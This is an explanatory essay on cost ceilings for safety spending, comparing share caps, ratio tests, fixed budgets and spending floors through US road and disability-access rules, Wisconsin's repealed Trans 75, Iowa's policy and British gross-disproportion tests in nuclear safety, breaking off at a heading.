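# Cost ceilings on safety measures in high-hazard industries and in AI development

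## What a cost ceiling on safety is

A cost ceiling on safety is any rule that lets an organisation forgo a safety measure once the measure's cost passes a stated limit. Road builders, nuclear operators, railways and oil refiners have all worked under such limits. Some limits are a percentage of the whole project's price, while others are a multiple of the harm, in money, that the measure would prevent. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same choice over the costs of testing their models for dangerous abilities and checking what the models do in use. Whether a ceiling on these costs is defensible depends a good deal on which kind it is.

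There are three usual reasons for having a cost ceiling. First, money is scarce, and spending it on one measure has an opportunity cost, which HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, defines as the value of the next best alternative use. Second, returns diminish, because engineers tend to fit the cheap and effective protections early, and later ones cost more and achieve less. Third, a known limit makes decisions predictable, so a firm can price its project in advance and a regulator can treat similar firms alike.

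### Expected harm and marginal cost

Most safety measures guard against accidents that probably would never have happened anyway. To value such a measure, analysts use expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the harms and years in question. For example, a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills three people comes to 0.3 expected deaths, which is the average number of deaths per site across a great many similar sites.

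The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* used by inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes a worked example for an imaginary chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340. The plant will run for 25 years, and the chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year. The expected number of deaths over that period is therefore 0.005 (20 × 1/100,000 × 25). At £1,336,800 per death, the official value in 2003, those expected deaths are valued at £6,684. The injuries add about £2,600, for a total of £9,283.

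On this reckoning, removing the risk of an explosion that would kill twenty people is worth less than £10,000, before any weighting in favour of safety. The figure is this low because the estimated probability is so low. If the analysts had put the chance at 1 in 1,000 per year, the benefit would have been a hundred times larger. Sometimes analysts cannot attach probabilities to the possible outcomes at all, and HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) reserves the word "uncertainty" for these cases. Expected harm then cannot be calculated unless someone guesses the probabilities.

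The relevant cost is the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of the next step beyond what the organisation has already done or decided to do. Suppose a fire system comes in two versions. The basic one costs $1m and prevents 0.2 expected deaths, and the deluxe one costs $2m and prevents 0.22. On average the deluxe version costs about $9m per expected death prevented, which may sound acceptable. But this average hides the poor value of the upgrade from basic to deluxe, which costs $1m and prevents only 0.02 more expected deaths, or $50m per expected death prevented. A firm could also use bundling to justify doing nothing, by pricing only the deluxe version and finding it too expensive. HSE prevents this by counting only the costs necessary for the risk reduction, with "no gold plating".

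### The value of preventing a fatality

To compare expected deaths with dollars, an authority needs a dollar value for the benefit of reducing risk across a population by one expected death. This is called the value of preventing a fatality, or, by American agencies, the value of a statistical life. One common way to estimate it is to ask people what they would pay for a small improvement in their own safety. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay $10m to prevent one expected death.

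The figure's name is easy to misunderstand. HM Treasury stresses that the figure is the value of a small change in the risk of losing a life, not the value of the life itself, and that it should not be used in emergencies or rescues. It would not apply, for example, to rescuing a miner trapped underground. The Treasury adds that leaving the figure out of an appraisal would amount to valuing human safety at zero.

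The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1m for 2012. The method has not changed since, and the increase reflects prices and real incomes. In Britain, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is for the loss of life itself and £570,000 is for financial costs such as lost output. British transport bodies use similar figures. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £2,411,659 for a road death, in 2023 prices despite the title. At an illustrative exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the HSE value is about $2.9m, so the US value is nearly five times as large.

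A firm that weighed safety spending only against its own losses would spend far too little, though its choice would be rational by its own accounts. HSE estimates that a workplace death costs the employer £111,200, about a twentieth of what it costs society.

### Four rules

A **share cap** limits spending on a safety measure to a percentage of the whole project cost or budget (the base). American rules for roads and buildings, for instance, use 20 per cent. To apply a share cap, an organisation needs only the cost of the measure and the cost of the project. It doesn't have to estimate probability or put a price on a death, so the rule takes little work to use and is hard to dispute.

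A **ratio test** compares a measure's cost with the money value of the harm it should prevent. Under HSE's version, a measure is not worth doing for the risk reduction it achieves if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, an organisation may refuse any measure that costs more than its benefit. British safety law is stricter. It allows refusal only where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so the factor must be above 1.

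The stricter version also shifts the burden of proof. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, contrasts it with ordinary project appraisal, in which the proposer must show that a project's benefits outweigh its costs. Under safety law, the operator is presumed to take the measure unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Transport for London typically sets the limit at three times the benefit, and ScotRail has used about the same figure. Most of the operators the regulator interviewed, however, had no fixed factor and said they judged each case on its merits.

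The same test can lead a company to accept one safety measure and refuse another. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) describes how Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, used a cost-benefit tool on recommendations from accident investigators. After two accidents, Network Rail accepted better control of trackside vegetation because the safety benefit outweighed the cost. After a collision at Salisbury, it refused to alter existing train protection equipment, partly on cost-benefit grounds and partly because the change would not have dealt with the poor wheel grip that the investigation found.

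British regulators do not decide by the ratio of cost to benefit alone. HSE will not accept it as an argument against established good practice or a statutory duty, or as a defence of an intolerable risk. Some benefits are also hard to price. For public spending generally, HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects arbitrary cut-offs and holds that a project whose priced benefits fall short of its costs is not automatically poor value.

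A **fixed budget** is a sum that an organisation sets for safety before it knows the measures and their benefits. The ceiling on any one measure is then whatever remains of the budget. Network Rail is close to this position. Each of its measures is subject to a ratio test, but it pays for them from a five-year funding settlement, and the Office of Rail and Road describes Network Rail's funding for risk in the current period as limited. Measures that pass the test can therefore still have to compete for money.

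A **spending floor** requires an organisation to spend at least a stated amount or share on safety. Unlike a ceiling, it never excuses leaving out a safety measure. "20 per cent for safety" can mean either a floor or a cap, so people who agree on the phrase may be agreeing to opposite rules.

### One road, two measures

Suppose a road authority is rebuilding a dangerous stretch of road and is considering a central barrier. The barrier costs $2.5m and is expected to prevent 0.3 deaths over its life. If the authority values preventing a death at a round $10m, the benefit is $3m, which is $0.5m more than the cost.

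The whole project might cost $10m on easy ground and $20m on ground that needs blasting. The traffic, the speeds and the danger to drivers would be the same in both cases.

Under a 20 per cent share cap, the limit is $2m for the $10m project on easy ground and $4m for the $20m project on hard ground. The authority may therefore leave the $2.5m barrier out of the first project but not the second, so whether drivers get a barrier depends on the rock under the road. A ratio test with factor 1 requires the barrier in both projects, because its $2.5m cost divided by its $3m benefit is 0.83. A fixed safety budget of $2m excludes it from both, because the barrier costs $500,000 more than the budget.

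The authority also has a proposal for new lighting, which would cost $1.5m and prevent 0.03 expected deaths, a benefit of $0.3m. The cost is five times the benefit, so a ratio test with a factor of 3 excuses the authority from installing it. The share cap does not excuse the authority, even in the $10m project, because $1.5m is below the $2m limit.

| Rule | Barrier, $10m project | Barrier, $20m project | Lighting, $10m project |
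|---|---|---|---|
| Share cap of 20 per cent | Excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| Ratio test, factor 1 | Required | Required | Excused |
| Ratio test, factor 3 | Required | Required | Excused |
| Fixed budget of $2m | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

On the $10m project, then, the share cap lets the authority skip a barrier that prevents deaths at about $8m each, but gives it no grounds to refuse lights that prevent them at $50m each. The fixed budget has the same effect, because it covers the lights but not the barrier. A spending floor would not single out the better-value measure either. A 20 per cent floor on the $20m project is $4m, exactly the price of the barrier and the lights together, so an authority with no other measures to choose from would have to buy both.

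The ratio test gives sensible answers here, but they depend on numbers that somebody had to choose. If the HSE value replaces the round $10m, again at $1.30 to the pound, the barrier's benefit falls from $3m to about $0.9m, and its cost becomes 2.8 times its benefit. A test with a factor of 3 would still require the barrier, but a test with a factor of 1 would not. The ceiling is the factor multiplied by the value of preventing a fatality, so the factor alone gives little information about it. Three times the HSE value is about $8.8m per expected death, which is well below the American value with a factor of 1.

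The estimate of deaths prevented is even less certain. HSE warns that inputs to these calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the analyst has already used the extreme values, a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. The lighting's result of 5 exceeds the limit of 3 by a factor of only about 1.7, so an authority with data that poor could not safely treat the question as settled.

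### The two errors of a share cap

The road example reflects a general difference between a share cap and a ratio test. Here *c* is the cost of a measure, *b* is the money value of its benefit, *P* is the base, *s* is the percentage and *k* is the disproportion factor. The measure is not required under a share cap when *c* is greater than *s* × *P*, or under a ratio test when *c* is greater than *k* × *b*. The limit on cost therefore depends on the base under a share cap and on the benefit under a ratio test.

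A share cap can excuse a project from a worthwhile measure when the measure costs more than *s* × *P* but less than its benefit, as with the barrier on the $10m project. It can also fail to excuse a project from a wasteful measure when the measure costs more than *k* × *b* but less than *s* × *P*, as with the lighting. Both errors arise because the base does not measure risk. They would shrink if the base rose and fell with the available benefit, and sometimes it may roughly do so, since a bigger road can carry more traffic and more traffic means more people to protect. But blasting rock raises the base without endangering more drivers, and a cheap project can be very dangerous.

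Choosing a different percentage does not help either. A higher cap excuses fewer measures, both worthwhile and wasteful, and a lower cap excuses more of both. On the $10m project, the authority would have to install both the barrier and the lighting under a 25 per cent cap, and neither under a 10 per cent cap. Because the barrier costs more than the lighting, no percentage would excuse the authority from the lighting but not the barrier.

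## The 20 per cent rules for American roads and buildings

Since February 2000, American road agencies have worked with a 20 per cent cap on the share of a project's cost that goes to sidewalks and cycle lanes. The cap comes from *Accommodating Bicycle and Pedestrian Travel*, a policy statement that the U.S. Department of Transportation issued partly for safety reasons. The department wrote that deaths and injuries among walkers and cyclists were still "stubbornly high" and that decades of building highways for cars alone had made walking and cycling more dangerous.

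The department blamed much of the problem on the order in which engineers designed roads. They started at the centreline, drew the traffic lanes and the space for breakdowns, and often ran out of room before they got to the sidewalk. The new policy made walkways and bikeways the default whenever an agency built or rebuilt a road in an urban area. An agency could leave them out only if the law barred walkers and cyclists from the road, if there was no need for them (because few people lived nearby, for instance), or if the cost would be "excessively disproportionate to the need or probable use". The department defined "excessively disproportionate" as more than 20 per cent of the cost of the larger project.

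### A test of need that measures size

Those two sentences conflict, because the first compares the cost of a sidewalk with the good it would do and the second compares it with the price of the road. The definition can therefore lead to both errors of a share cap. A $300,000 sidewalk that 500 children a day would use to get to school comes to 30 per cent of a $1m road job, so the agency may drop it. A sidewalk at the same price for 20 people a day comes to 6 per cent of a $5m job and goes ahead.

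The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the department's roads arm, had earlier sent its field offices interim guidance that gave, as one example of an exceptional case, a project where the cost was high in relation to the overall project and the likely number of users. The final definition left out use. The separate exception for places with no need partly makes up for this, because it covers sidewalks that hardly anyone would walk on. But a sidewalk on a busy street can still be left out if it would add up to 25 per cent of the project's cost.

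The figure is also odd given what the policy's advisers recommended. Congress asked for the guidance in 1998 and told the department to deal with demand, traffic volume and speed, safety, terrain, cost and sight distance. The FHWA set up a task force of officials, engineers' associations, walking and cycling groups and disability organisations. Its members found plenty of manuals on how to build a sidewalk but very little on when to build one. Even so, they advised against writing warrants, which are fixed conditions, such as a traffic count, that a site must meet before it qualifies for a facility. They said that warrants left little room for engineering judgement and that agencies had often used them to avoid building anything.

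Like a warrant, the 20 per cent limit is a fixed condition. Under a warrant, though, nobody builds until the site meets the condition, whereas under the cap the agency builds unless it can show that the cost is over the limit. An agency that would rather not build can still aim for a cost estimate above the limit. The clause comes with no calculation to explain why the limit is 20 per cent rather than 10 or 30.

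The department required a senior manager to approve each exception and the agency to document it with supporting data. Six months after the policy came out, Burbank (2000) wrote in a memorandum to the FHWA's field offices, *Supplementary Design Guidance for Bicycle and Pedestrian Projects*, that they should use the 20 per cent figure "in an advisory rather than an absolute sense". She also said that the policy's other number, a traffic level of 1,000 vehicles a day above which rural roads should get paved shoulders, could vary from state to state.

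If the figure is only advisory, a manager can still consider need and use, approving the school sidewalk at 30 per cent and turning down a pointless one at 10 per cent. But decisions become less predictable, because a manager who dislikes sidewalks has the same discretion as one who likes them. This probably mattered less at federal level, where the whole policy was only a recommended approach that state and local agencies could adopt or ignore, than it would in a state that turned the figure into law.

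### Wisconsin's binding version

Wisconsin's 2009 budget act required the state's transport department to ensure that every new or rebuilt highway that received state or federal money had sidewalks and bikeways, subject to five exceptions, including the 20 per cent clause. According to the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Report of the Department of Transportation on the Final Rule Draft*, the law closely followed the model policy of the National Complete Streets Coalition, which campaigns for roads that suit all users, not only drivers.

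Once the figure was binding, the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Bikeways and Sidewalks in Highway Projects* (2010) defined how to calculate it. This rule, known as Trans 75, took effect in January 2011. The percentage was based on the construction cost that engineers estimated during preliminary design, which included the sidewalks and bikeways themselves and any extra land, but not the cost of design.

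Only the marginal cost of the sidewalk or bikeway counted on the other side of the fraction. If a road needed a gravel shoulder anyway, and paving the shoulder would turn it into a bikeway, the authority could count the paving but not the gravel. The cost of rebuilding an existing sidewalk counted as zero. If the authority's existing strip of land would have had enough room for the sidewalk without an added traffic lane, only a fifth of the price of the new land counted against the sidewalk. Without this provision, an authority could widen the road for cars, push the sidewalk onto land it had to buy, and then declare the sidewalk too expensive.

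Trans 75 included worked examples for a project estimated to cost $1.5m, made up of $1,150,000 for the roadway, $250,000 for sidewalks on both sides and $100,000 for bikeways on both sides.

| Sidewalks already there | Cost that counts | Share of $1.5m | What the authority builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | $100,000 | 7 per cent | Everything |
| One side | $225,000 | 15 per cent | Everything |
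| None | $350,000 | 23 per cent | Up to $300,000 worth |

Only a street that had no sidewalks to begin with can end up with less than the full set, and that is presumably where walkers need them most. Because only marginal cost counts, the worse a street is at the start, the more likely it is to reach the cap.

The last row also softens the cap. If the cost went over 20 per cent, the authority still had to spend up to 20 per cent on whichever sidewalks and bikeways, or parts of them, gave the best value, and it had to consider sidewalks first. The package in the example therefore loses $50,000 of work, whereas a simple cut-off would have let the authority drop all $350,000.

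This duty to spend up to the cap greatly weakens an authority's incentive to raise its cost estimate. Under a simple cut-off, an authority that raises its estimate from 19 per cent to 21 per cent saves the entire cost of the sidewalk. Under the duty, it saves only the part above 20 per cent. The duty also makes the cap something like a spending floor in expensive cases, because the authority must spend roughly 20 per cent however far the full package exceeds the limit.

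An authority that wanted the exception had to justify it in writing. The state could then release money for the project only if the secretary of transportation, or a deputy who knew the purpose of such facilities, found that the exception applied. Trans 75 treated lack of need separately, with its own thresholds. On some rural roads, an authority could leave out a bikeway if the road carried fewer than 750 vehicles a day and fewer than 25 cyclists. In most built-up areas, it could never leave out a sidewalk for lack of need, but it could still leave one out on grounds of cost, under the limit of 20 per cent of the project.

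### The repeal

The rule lasted four and a half years. In 2015 the governor proposed to repeal the whole requirement, and his budget papers put the savings at $3.7m a year. The Wisconsin Legislative Fiscal Bureau found in *Repeal of Statute Requiring Bicycle and Pedestrian Facilities* (2015) that this figure was the average amount the state spent each year on the sidewalks and bikeways that the law covered, not an estimate of savings. The transport department would still build many of these under federal rules and its own design standards.

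According to a project-by-project analysis of 2013–15, the department would have left out the bicycle parts of only two projects without the law. Those parts cost $381,000 in total, or $190,500 a year, about a nineteenth of the governor's figure. The governor's staff had mistakenly counted total cost where only marginal cost matters, which Trans 75 forbade road authorities to do.

If the law added only two sets of bicycle facilities in two years, it achieved little and repealing it saved little, at least on the projects in the analysis. The Bureau didn't say how many projects had used the 20 per cent exception, so its figures don't show whether the cap was tight or loose.

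The arguments that the Bureau recorded were about whether there should be a duty to provide the facilities. None was about the percentage, and nobody seems to have cared much where the ceiling was. Some local governments didn't want the facilities, partly because they would have to maintain them, and after the designs were finished a few had withdrawn their agreement to do so. Others objected that walkers and cyclists do not pay into the state's transport fund for their use of the roads. Supporters had originally argued that putting in a sidewalk while building a road is cheaper than adding one later.

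The legislature kept the statute but reversed its effect. As the Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Frequently Asked Questions to Bicycle & Pedestrian State Statute 84.01 (35)* (2015) explained, the state now had only to give "due consideration" to sidewalks and bikeways. It could not add them to a state-funded project unless every municipality along the route had passed a resolution in favour, or the federal government had made them a condition of its funding. Trans 75 and its cost cap were abolished. A cost ceiling only makes sense as an exception to a duty, and after July 2015 the state no longer needed an exception to leave out a sidewalk, even one that cost only 2 per cent of the project.

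Democratic legislators have since tried to restore the old rule. The Wisconsin State Legislature's *2023 Assembly Bill 843* (2023) would have brought back the duty, the 20 per cent clause and the secretary's review. Legislators introduced a bill with the same title, the Wisconsin State Legislature's *Assembly Bill 334* (2025), in July 2025. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page *WI SB343 2025* (2025) lists the Senate version as failed.

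### When a sidewalk costs more than a fifth

The effect of a 20 per cent cap depends on how often sidewalks and bikeways cost that much. The best figures come from North Carolina, where *Quantifying Incidental Bicycle & Pedestrian Costs in Highway Projects* (Chesser, Kozar and McManus, 2014) examined the contracts for 70 projects that the state's head office put out between July 2011 and June 2014. The projects cost $847.7m in total, including $19.9m, or 2.35 per cent, for the walking and cycling parts. That share would have to rise more than eightfold to reach the cap.

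Bridges were different because adding a sidewalk requires a wider bridge. Where engineers had to widen a bridge for walkers, the extra width accounted for 22.6 per cent of its cost. An agency could therefore use a 20 per cent exception most easily on a bridge. Leaving out the sidewalk also does the most lasting damage there, because widening a bridge later is expensive. The U.S. Department of Transportation had recognized this in 2000, and suggested that agencies build a bridge that would stand for 50 years wide enough for walkers and cyclists, even if there were no sidewalks at either end yet.

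Whether a sidewalk's cost exceeds the 20 per cent cap depends on where the project begins and ends. A $2m bridge might include $450,000 of extra width for a sidewalk. If the authority builds the bridge as its own project, the extra width is 22.5 per cent of the cost and the authority may leave it out. If the bridge is part of a $10m highway contract, the extra width is 4.5 per cent and the authority must keep the sidewalk. Trans 75 had no rule on how to set a project's boundaries.

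The North Carolina average is based on projects that the state's staff knew contained something for walkers or cyclists, so it would leave out any project from which an engineer had cut an expensive sidewalk. The figures therefore show what agencies paid for the sidewalks they built, but little about the ones they refused. Both the study and the Fiscal Bureau's paper cover only costs, so neither shows how leaving out a sidewalk affects the number of people hurt.

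Chesser and colleagues ran into another difficulty that applies to share caps generally. North Carolina did not routinely record whether it had widened a bridge for pedestrians, so the team had to estimate what each bridge would have cost without the sidewalk and subtract that from the actual cost. A share cap depends on the marginal cost of a measure, which the accounts do not show when engineers have built the measure into a larger structure. Someone who wants the sidewalk's share to exceed 20 per cent can raise the estimate by assuming that the bridge without it would have been cheaper.

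### Versions with a sliding number, or none

The phrase "excessively disproportionate to the need or probable use" is older than the percentage. The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 36.81.122* (1974) required road programmes to include bicycle paths and lanes wherever reasonably practicable, unless the cost met that description. The law sets no percentage, so an official who applies it must judge the cost against how many people would use the path. But nobody outside the office can easily show that the official got it wrong.

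Selah, a small city in the same state, took the opposite approach and removed need and use from its cost exception entirely. The Selah Municipal Code's *Exceptions* (2021) requires no facilities for walkers or cyclists on a new street if they would cost more than 20 per cent of the project. This is at least candid, because the federal definition never measured need or use.

Some of Wisconsin's neighbours had no cost percentage. When the Wisconsin Department of Transportation surveyed them in 2010, Illinois had the kind of warrants that the federal task force had advised against, five for cycling and six for walking. Minnesota gave its officials 12 factors to consider when deciding on a lane, but apparently did not require them to build one.

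Iowa has made the most serious attempt to tie the percentage to need. Iowa DOT's *Complete Street Policy* (2018) has applied to the state's own road projects since 2020, and its latest revision, in May 2025, changed only a clause about an advisory committee. In cities the limit is a flat 20 per cent. On rural roads it depends on how suitable the road already is for cycling and how many of five "need tests" the project passes. The tests cover whether the route is in a cycling or walking plan, whether it would link existing or planned bikeways, whether it is close to a city, whether there are schools, jobs, homes or parks within half a mile, and whether cyclists use it as a recognised route or at least 25 a day would probably use it.

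| Road's present condition for cycling | 3 or more tests passed | 2 passed | 1 passed | None passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 10 per cent | 0 |
| Moderate | 15 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 0 |
| Good | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent | 0 |

On a $5m project along a road that is poor for cycling, the limit is $1m if the project passes three tests, $500,000 if it passes one, and nothing if it passes none. This is clearly better than a flat rate, but the limit is still a percentage of the project's cost, so it would double on a $10m project along the same road.

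The tests are also optional. If staff don't run them, the limit is 20 per cent. Results can lower that limit but not raise it, so the table can correct only the error of building too much. Staff therefore have a reason to run the tests only when they expect a low score, and a road with an exceptional need for a bikeway gets the same limit as an untested road.

Two other features of Iowa's policy show how much a cap's effect depends on the clauses around it. First, there is no duty at all if the state would have to buy land for the facility, however little the land would cost. Wisconsin had instead included land in the cost it compared with the percentage limit. Second, a facility that exceeds the limit may still be built. The department may scale it down until it fits, or a town can have the full version if somebody other than the department pays, in which case the ceiling affects only who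 pays.

The National Complete Streets Coalition, whose model policy Wisconsin had followed, leaves the percentage out. Hanzlik (2023), in *A strong Complete Streets policy allows only clear exceptions (element #4)*, lists the exceptions the Coalition approves, and the one for cost contains only the old phrase about need and probable use. The Coalition relies instead on procedure. It asks agencies to publish each proposed exception before anyone approves it and to name the official who decides, ideally a senior manager. When it scores a city's policy out of 100, it gives up to 8 points for exceptions: 4 for using only those on the list, 2 for naming the official and 2 for public notice.

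Hanzlik argues that a short, closed list prevents "backroom dealings" because powerful people cannot invent a new excuse for a project they care about. This is convincing for most of the list, since anyone can see whether a road is closed to cyclists or a water main has burst. It is less convincing for cost, because without a number officials can interpret "excessively disproportionate" however they want, and the public has nothing to check their decision against. With a number, the public can check the calculation but cannot argue that the sidewalk is worth the money anyway. The federal policy after Burbank's memorandum is a compromise that uses a percentage to trigger a senior manager's review but lets the manager decide on need. This is probably the better arrangement for a road agency, provided somebody reads the manager's reasons.

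### Accessible routes in altered buildings

The other well-known 20 per cent rule, from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, applies to buildings and concerns access, not safety. A flight of steps is certain to shut out a wheelchair user, so there is no accident to prevent and no probability to estimate. When some commenters asked the Justice Department to cover emergency exits in this part of its regulations, it declined and left the exits to a separate set of standards. The rule's design is useful here because its drafters had to deal with several problems that the road rules do not resolve.

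A business that alters an area containing a "primary function", such as a bank lobby or a restaurant dining room, must also make the path of travel to that area accessible. The path means the entrance, the route through the building, and the restrooms, telephones and drinking fountains that serve the area. Under the current text of the rule, section 36.403 in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), the business does not have to do work on the path that is disproportionate to the alteration. The limit is 20 per cent of the cost of altering the primary function area.

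Unlike the figure for roads, this one has a record of how it was chosen. Congress said only that the cost must not be "disproportionate" and left the Attorney General to set the limit. The Justice Department explained its decision in a 1991 commentary, which the accessibility website Corada reprints as *28 CFR Part 36, Appendix C*. Two committees of the House of Representatives had suggested 30 per cent. The department thought a lower figure might be appropriate and asked the public to comment on 10, 20 or 30. Groups for disabled people generally wanted 30 or more, and businesses wanted 10 or less. The department chose 20, which it said would provide access without causing economic hardship.

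The 20 per cent limit was a compromise between the two groups. The commentary does not cover how many people would gain access to buildings under a 20 per cent limit compared with a 30 per cent limit, or how many businesses would be in financial trouble at 30. Compromise was a reasonable way to settle the dispute, and the process was more open than most. But the number reflects the two sides' positions in 1991, and there is no reason to expect it to suit any other kind of measure.

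#### The choice of base

The Justice Department defined the base more carefully. It used only the cost of altering the primary function area and left out the accessibility work, because including that work would make the total change as the work went on. On Wisconsin's third street, the full accessibility package was $350,000 in a total of $1.5m, so the limit was $300,000. But if the authority builds only $300,000 worth, the total falls to $1.45m, and 20 per cent of that is $290,000. With each recalculation the limit falls further, until it settles at $287,500, which is 25 per cent of the $1.15m roadway cost. Wisconsin avoided this by fixing the estimate once, during preliminary design. Under the Justice Department's rule, the limit on the same street would have been $230,000 from the start, $70,000 less than under Wisconsin's.

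Project size is also a more sensible basis for the cap on buildings than on roads, because the building cap limits how much one decision can cost the person who makes it. A business that decides to refit its dining room must also do extra work in another part of the building, and Congress accepted that this work could be unreasonably burdensome compared with the refit. If replacing a carpet meant rebuilding the entrance, a shop might well keep the old carpet, and nobody would gain. Many commenters worried that trivial jobs would trigger the duty, so the department exempted changes to windows, hardware, controls, electrical outlets and signs.

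This argument works only because the cap covers so little. It does not apply to new buildings, which must be accessible unless the terrain makes that structurally impracticable, or to the altered area itself, which the business must make accessible "to the maximum extent feasible". A business that has used the cap also has a separate duty to remove barriers from its existing premises where this is easy to do without much expense. Public bodies have a stricter duty. According to Justice Department guidance that Corada reprints, they cannot use the 20 per cent limit as a defence if their programmes are inaccessible. They would have to show an undue financial and administrative burden, which has no fixed financial test.

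A road agency that leaves out a sidewalk under a 20 per cent rule has no such second duty. The U.S. Department of Transportation described access for disabled people as a civil right that project costs could not limit. But it also pointed out that the Act does not require anyone to build a walkway where there is none, only to make a walkway accessible when building or altering it.

#### Spending up to the limit

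A business whose accessibility work would cost more than 20 per cent must still do as much as it can for 20 per cent. Corada's *Prioritization*, a page from a guide to the Act's standards, makes clear that this holds even if the path never becomes fully accessible. The regulation gives the order in which to spend the money:

1. an accessible entrance
2. an accessible route to the altered area
3. at least one accessible restroom for each sex, or a single unisex one
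4. accessible telephones
5. accessible drinking fountains
6. where possible, other things such as parking, storage and alarms

Suppose a bank refits its lobby for $200,000, which gives a limit of $40,000. A ramp and a new door would cost $18,000, widening the route inside $15,000, and rebuilding the restroom $25,000. The total of $58,000 exceeds the limit, so the bank does not have to do everything. It must do the entrance and the route for $33,000. The remaining $7,000 won't pay for rebuilding the restroom, but it might pay for grab bars there or an accessible telephone.

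The order ensures that the money goes first to the work that matters most, which a percentage alone cannot do. Without it, the bank could spend its $40,000 on the restroom and a drinking fountain behind a door that a wheelchair user cannot get through. Wisconsin's road rule had a looser order, with sidewalks first and then whatever gave the best value. Such an order has to suit the rule's purpose. Alarms come last here because they do little to get anyone into the building, but in a safety rule they would presumably be near the top.

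One objection is that a partly accessible path may be useless. If the bank's entrance alone cost $60,000, the $40,000 would not cover it, and the bank would spend the money on things further down the list that nobody in a wheelchair could reach. The rule only partly solves this problem. The duty applies again with each new alteration, so a later refit may pay for the missing part, but if the business never refits its lobby again, the 20 per cent it spent will have achieved very little.

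#### Splitting a project

Large items also give a business a reason to split up its work. Suppose a shop plans a $150,000 refit and needs a $25,000 ramp. The limit on the whole refit is $30,000, so the shop must build the ramp. If it does the work in three $50,000 stages instead, the limit on each stage is $10,000, which is not enough for the ramp.

The Justice Department blocked this in two ways. First, a business may not evade the duty by making a series of small alterations that it could have made as one. This rule alone would be hard to enforce, because an inspector would have to prove what the owner could have done, so there is also a rule that adds up costs. If a business alters an area without making the path to it accessible, and then alters that area or another on the same path within three years, the cost of all the alterations in those three years counts towards the base. By the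 third stage the shop's base is $150,000 again, its limit is $30,000, and it must build the ramp.

The calculation requires no evidence of intent, so it covers businesses that split a project innocently as well as those that did so on purpose. That seems fair, because an owner's good intentions don't help a wheelchair user get inside. But the count goes back only three years, so an owner who refits one room every four years can keep each job's limit below the price of the ramp indefinitely.

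## Gross disproportion in British nuclear safety

A British nuclear operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The size of the project does not affect this test, so an operator gains nothing by splitting a project into stages. Lawyers and economists disagree about how much the word "grossly" adds, and the government plans to define it in legislation.

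### The test in law

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. Mining law required owners to make roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Coal Board argued that propping up every roadway in every mine would cost too much. In 1949 the Court of Appeal found against the Board because it had not justified leaving this stretch unsupported.

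Lord Justice Asquith described the owner's decision as weighing, on a pair of scales, the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner must do this before any accident, and has a defence only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Parliament used the same wording in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work endangers, "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Inspectors usually call the duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires an operator that has finished one improvement to consider the next.

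The European Commission challenged the British wording before the European Court of Justice in Case C-127/05. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and allowed exceptions only for events that were unforeseeable or that no amount of care could have prevented. The Commission argued that Britain had in effect added an exception for measures that cost too much. The court dismissed the case in 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording fell short of the directive. The court therefore gave no guidance on what ratio of cost to benefit is high enough to justify omitting a safety measure.

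### Three bands of risk

After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1987 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the framework to all industries. The framework has three bands.

| Band | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Regulator's approach |
|---|---|---|
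| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 10,000 | Demands urgent action and may stop the activity |
| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Checks that the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Does not usually ask for more |

For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which became independent of HSE in 2014, turned these bands into nine pairs of numbers for nuclear sites, each with an upper Basic Safety Level and a lower Basic Safety Objective. For a member of the public near a site in normal operation, the level is the legal dose limit of 1 millisievert (mSv) of radiation a year, and the objective is 0.02 mSv. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) traces the lower figure to a one-in-a-million risk of dying of cancer. Radiation experts assume that each sievert,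 or 1,000 mSv, adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, and that the risk falls in proportion at lower doses, so a one-in-a-million risk corresponds to 0.00002 sieverts (0.000001 ÷ 0.05), or 0.02 mSv.

The bands determine how closely ONR examines a risk, but the legal duty is the same in all three. An operator that could remove a tiny risk for £100 has to do so, even though no inspector is likely to ask it to. A risk can still be unacceptable after the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, in which case ONR may close the plant.

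### An ALARP decision in order

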